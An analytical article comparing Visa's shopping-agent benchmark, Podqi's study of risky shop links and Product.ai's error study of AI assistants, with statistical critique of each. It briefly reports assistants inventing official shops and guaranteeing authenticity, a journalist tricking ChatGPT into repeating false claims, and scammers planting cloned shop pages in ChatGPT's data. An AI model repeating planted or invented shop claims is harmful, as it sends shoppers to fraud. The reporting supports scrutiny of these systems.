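Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI companies on 15 shopping scenarios, three times each, for 45 runs per model and 990 in all. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the products were televisions, laptops and hair appliances, and that the shopper was another AI agent with a list of requirements. The shopper volunteered some requirements, and the model had to draw out the rest in conversation. In one scenario, the shopper asked for a new television and mentioned a brand a relative had recommended, but left out the budget, the gaming features and the video format of the family's home movies.

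To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product fitted. A model that picked a suitable television without finding out the budget would fail. Visa made uncovering every requirement a condition to exclude lucky guesses, but this makes the failure rate a poor measure of bad purchases. Only 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase, and some of the products bought may have been suitable even though the model hadn't asked enough questions. In the other failed runs, about 20% of all runs, the model bought nothing.

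The best models passed 37 of 45 runs (82.2%) and the worst passed 13 (28.9%). The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of their runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of that gap is built into the test, because a model had to uncover every requirement to pass.

Models passed 57.2% of single runs, but they passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. So about four in ten successful runs were on scenarios that the same model failed at least once. Seeing an agent choose well once is limited evidence that it will do so again.

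The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1% of the time, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. With 225 runs per group, this 17-point gap is unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that higher-tier models shop better. But the cost of a run also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model that asks more questions costs more at the same price per token, so its extra passes could come from the questions rather than its size.

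Visa has a commercial interest here because it sells payment services for AI agents under the name Visa Intelligent Commerce. It gains if more people let agents pay for things, and its survey found that only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to do so. Two months before the benchmark came out, Forestell (2026), Visa's chief product and strategy officer, wrote that the models' capability was not the obstacle, and that they could already find products "quite well". The benchmark results are hard to reconcile with that statement, so Visa doesn't seem to have designed the test to make agents look ready. A high failure rate could still help Visa sell services that promise more trust. Neither motive gives it an obvious reason to favour one AI company over another.

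### Where the Claude, GPT and Gemini models came

Roberts reports that a Google Gemini model and Meta's Muse shared first place. The article calls the Gemini model "Aragon 4", presumably meaning Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's two top models. A Claude model came third with 76% and an OpenAI model sixth with 64%, but Roberts doesn't give their versions or tiers.

Counted in runs, those scores are 37 for Gemini, 34 for Claude and 29 for OpenAI. The gap of five runs between Claude and OpenAI equals 11 points, and its margin of error would be about 19 points even if all the runs were independent. The order near the top could easily change if the test were repeated, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large for them to trade places.

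Visa's figures changed slightly within a week. In its Taiwan announcement, reported by 蘇 (2026) in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, the overall pass rate was 56.6%, or about six fewer passes out of 990. The average for the five most expensive models was 65% instead of 67.1%, or about five fewer passes. If one model lost all five, its score dropped by 11 points, as much as the gap between Claude and OpenAI. The highest and lowest scores stayed the same, and the announcement doesn't explain the change.

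In the No Hacks test, Claude Opus did better than every Google and OpenAI model, but the order of the other models is unknown. Visa's benchmark also places a Claude model above OpenAI's best, but it places a Gemini model above Claude. This disagreement isn't surprising, because the two tests reward different things. A model could ask all the right questions about a television, including the shopper's budget, and still believe a false "was" price.

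Visa's results also offer little evidence about how large and small models from the same vendor compare, because the test included only 22 models from 12 companies, an average of fewer than two per company.

### Risky shops in assistants' answers

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about shops for 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. It collected 6,795 answers in two rounds in September 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*), or 15 per brand from each service if Podqi divided them equally. The questions included "Does [brand] ship internationally?" and "What are their regional websites?" (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

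Podqi looked for three kinds of risky site: shops posing as a known brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a scammer could take it over later, and anyone following the assistant's old answer would reach a fake shop. At least one risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

These figures include answers that warned the shopper about the site. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it. Answers that recommended a risky site therefore made up about 5% of all answers.

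ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, cautioning the shopper in 24% of its answers with risky sites. If each service gave the same number of answers, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the study's roughly 55 warnings, while Perplexity and Gemini together warned in only about 3% of their answers with risky sites. Leaving out the answers with warnings lowers ChatGPT's rate of answers with risky sites from 8% to 6%, still above Gemini's.

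The order of the three services is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers about the same brand are probably correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.3, each service's 2,265 answers would be equivalent to about 436 independent ones. The gaps of 7 and 4 points between neighbouring services would then have margins of error of about 4 and 3 points.

How often risky sites appeared also varied with the question and the brand. They appeared in 16% of answers about regional shops and international delivery. They appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Sometimes an assistant made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the goods were authentic.

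The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds. That one-month drop is larger than the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini, so a ranking of live services can go out of date quickly. Antipov also points out that Podqi used prepared questions rather than real purchases, and the study can't show how many people followed a bad link or lost money.

Podqi ran the study and could gain customers among brands alarmed by the results, so it had a reason to define risk broadly. Counting abandoned addresses and sites that came with a warning raised the total. The broad definition matters less for the ranking, because it applied to all three services. Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites, while Perplexity cited its good results in independent tests.

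### Conflicting facts and wrong prices

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, tested whether assistants get product facts right. It asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions, five times each. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction over a detail that is easy to check. The rate was 97% for questions comparing two products and 75% for simple factual ones.

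Cawley (2026), in *Study*, reported this as assistants being wrong 86% of the time, which is a misreading. The 86% is a share of questions, and each question had about 40 answers from the eight versions. Suppose every answer had an independent 5% chance of containing an error. The share of questions with at least one error would be:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The true error rate was probably higher than 5%, because only repeatable conflicts counted. Still, the 86% is compatible with most individual answers being correct.

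Of 913 answers with a price that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listed price. When the price was wrong, the median error was $300. *研究揭 AI 購物助手近九成出錯 高價商品價差中位數達 300 美元* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, adds that one wrong answer in ten was off by $500 and that small errors were very rare. The products included expensive items such as laptops, mattresses and televisions.

Product.ai didn't test fake deals, but errors of this size could make them harder to detect. If an assistant estimates that a $700 television normally costs $1,000, it will calculate a $300 saving even if the shop claims none, and a shop's false claim of a $300 discount will match its estimate. If its estimate is too low, it could dismiss a genuine discount.

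Product.ai also reported how often each service made costly errors:

| Costly errors | Free version | Paid version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 56% | 54% |
| Claude | 44% | 21% |
| ChatGPT | not reported | 17% |
| Perplexity | not reported | 14% |

The News International doesn't define "costly error". The term probably covers more than wrong prices, since only 15% of the prices that Product.ai could check were wrong. Gemini's free version was also the least consistent of those tested: when Product.ai repeated a question, its answers conflicted in 29% of cases.

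Like Podqi, the company that ran the study benefits if shoppers stop trusting general-purpose assistants, because it offers the kind of checking those assistants seem to need. Perplexity dismissed the criticism even though it had the lowest reported error rate. The other three companies didn't respond.

### Why the rankings belong to whole products

Google came first in two of the tests and last in the other:

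| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa: runs passed by the model reported (higher is better) | 82% | 64% | 76% | not reported |
| Podqi: answers with a risky site (lower is better) | 4% | 8% | not tested | 15% |
| Product.ai: costly errors, paid version (lower is better) | 54% | 17% | 21% | 14% |

Visa's results come closest to a comparison of models, because every model faced the same scenarios and the same kind of simulated shopper. Podqi and Product.ai tested assistants as the public uses them, with each company's own search and filters, so any part of the product could have caused a good or bad result.

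Podqi found that Perplexity mentioned risky shops almost four times as often as Gemini. An assistant can name such a shop because its search found the site or because the model invented the address. Google runs the world's largest search engine, and its experience of removing bad sites could explain Gemini's low rate even if the model is no better at recognising them. Perplexity's live web search might give it more accurate product facts but also bring in more dubious shops. Neither study tested these explanations.

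Search systems differ in the pages they choose. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compared AI search services with Google search and found that the AI services strongly favoured independent sources over brands' own pages. That preference may help with product reviews but could be a drawback when a shopper asks for a brand's official website.

False material on the web can also end up in an assistant's answer. Landymore reports that a BBC journalist tricked ChatGPT into telling other users that the journalist was a champion hot dog eater. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers repeated a question.

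Claude's rate of costly errors fell from 44% in the free version to 21% in the paid version, while Gemini's fell by only two points. Claude's improvement doesn't by itself show that larger models make fewer errors, because the paid version may also have searched more or reasoned for longer. To measure the model's contribution, a tester would have to give several models the same search results, or change only the model inside one product.

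### Fake shops and false savings

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake copies of the websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm among ChatGPT's shopping results. Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that the copies advertised discounts of up to 80%, stole customers' payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that scammers might have planted fake pages in the data that ChatGPT uses.

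An agent that rejects very large discounts would avoid an 80% offer without noticing that the shop was fake, but it could still buy from a copied shop that charged ordinary prices. Opus's perfect score on the fake deal is therefore weak evidence that it would recognise a fake shop, and Podqi didn't test Claude. CBS News reported on the eve of Black Friday that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real shops and that shopping agents often couldn't tell the difference.

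The reverse problem is a real retailer that invents a "was" price. An agent could buy every fake deal of this kind and still get a perfect score on all three tests. Podqi wouldn't have counted the retailer's site as risky, because the shop is genuine. Product.ai could have marked the selling price as correct, and a model could pass Visa's test by buying the product as long as it met the shopper's requirements.

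A fake shop can cost the shopper far more than a false saving, because a real shop that advertises a false saving still delivers the product. An assistant that sends 4% of its users to fake shops could therefore do more financial harm than one that accepts a false saving 37% of the time.
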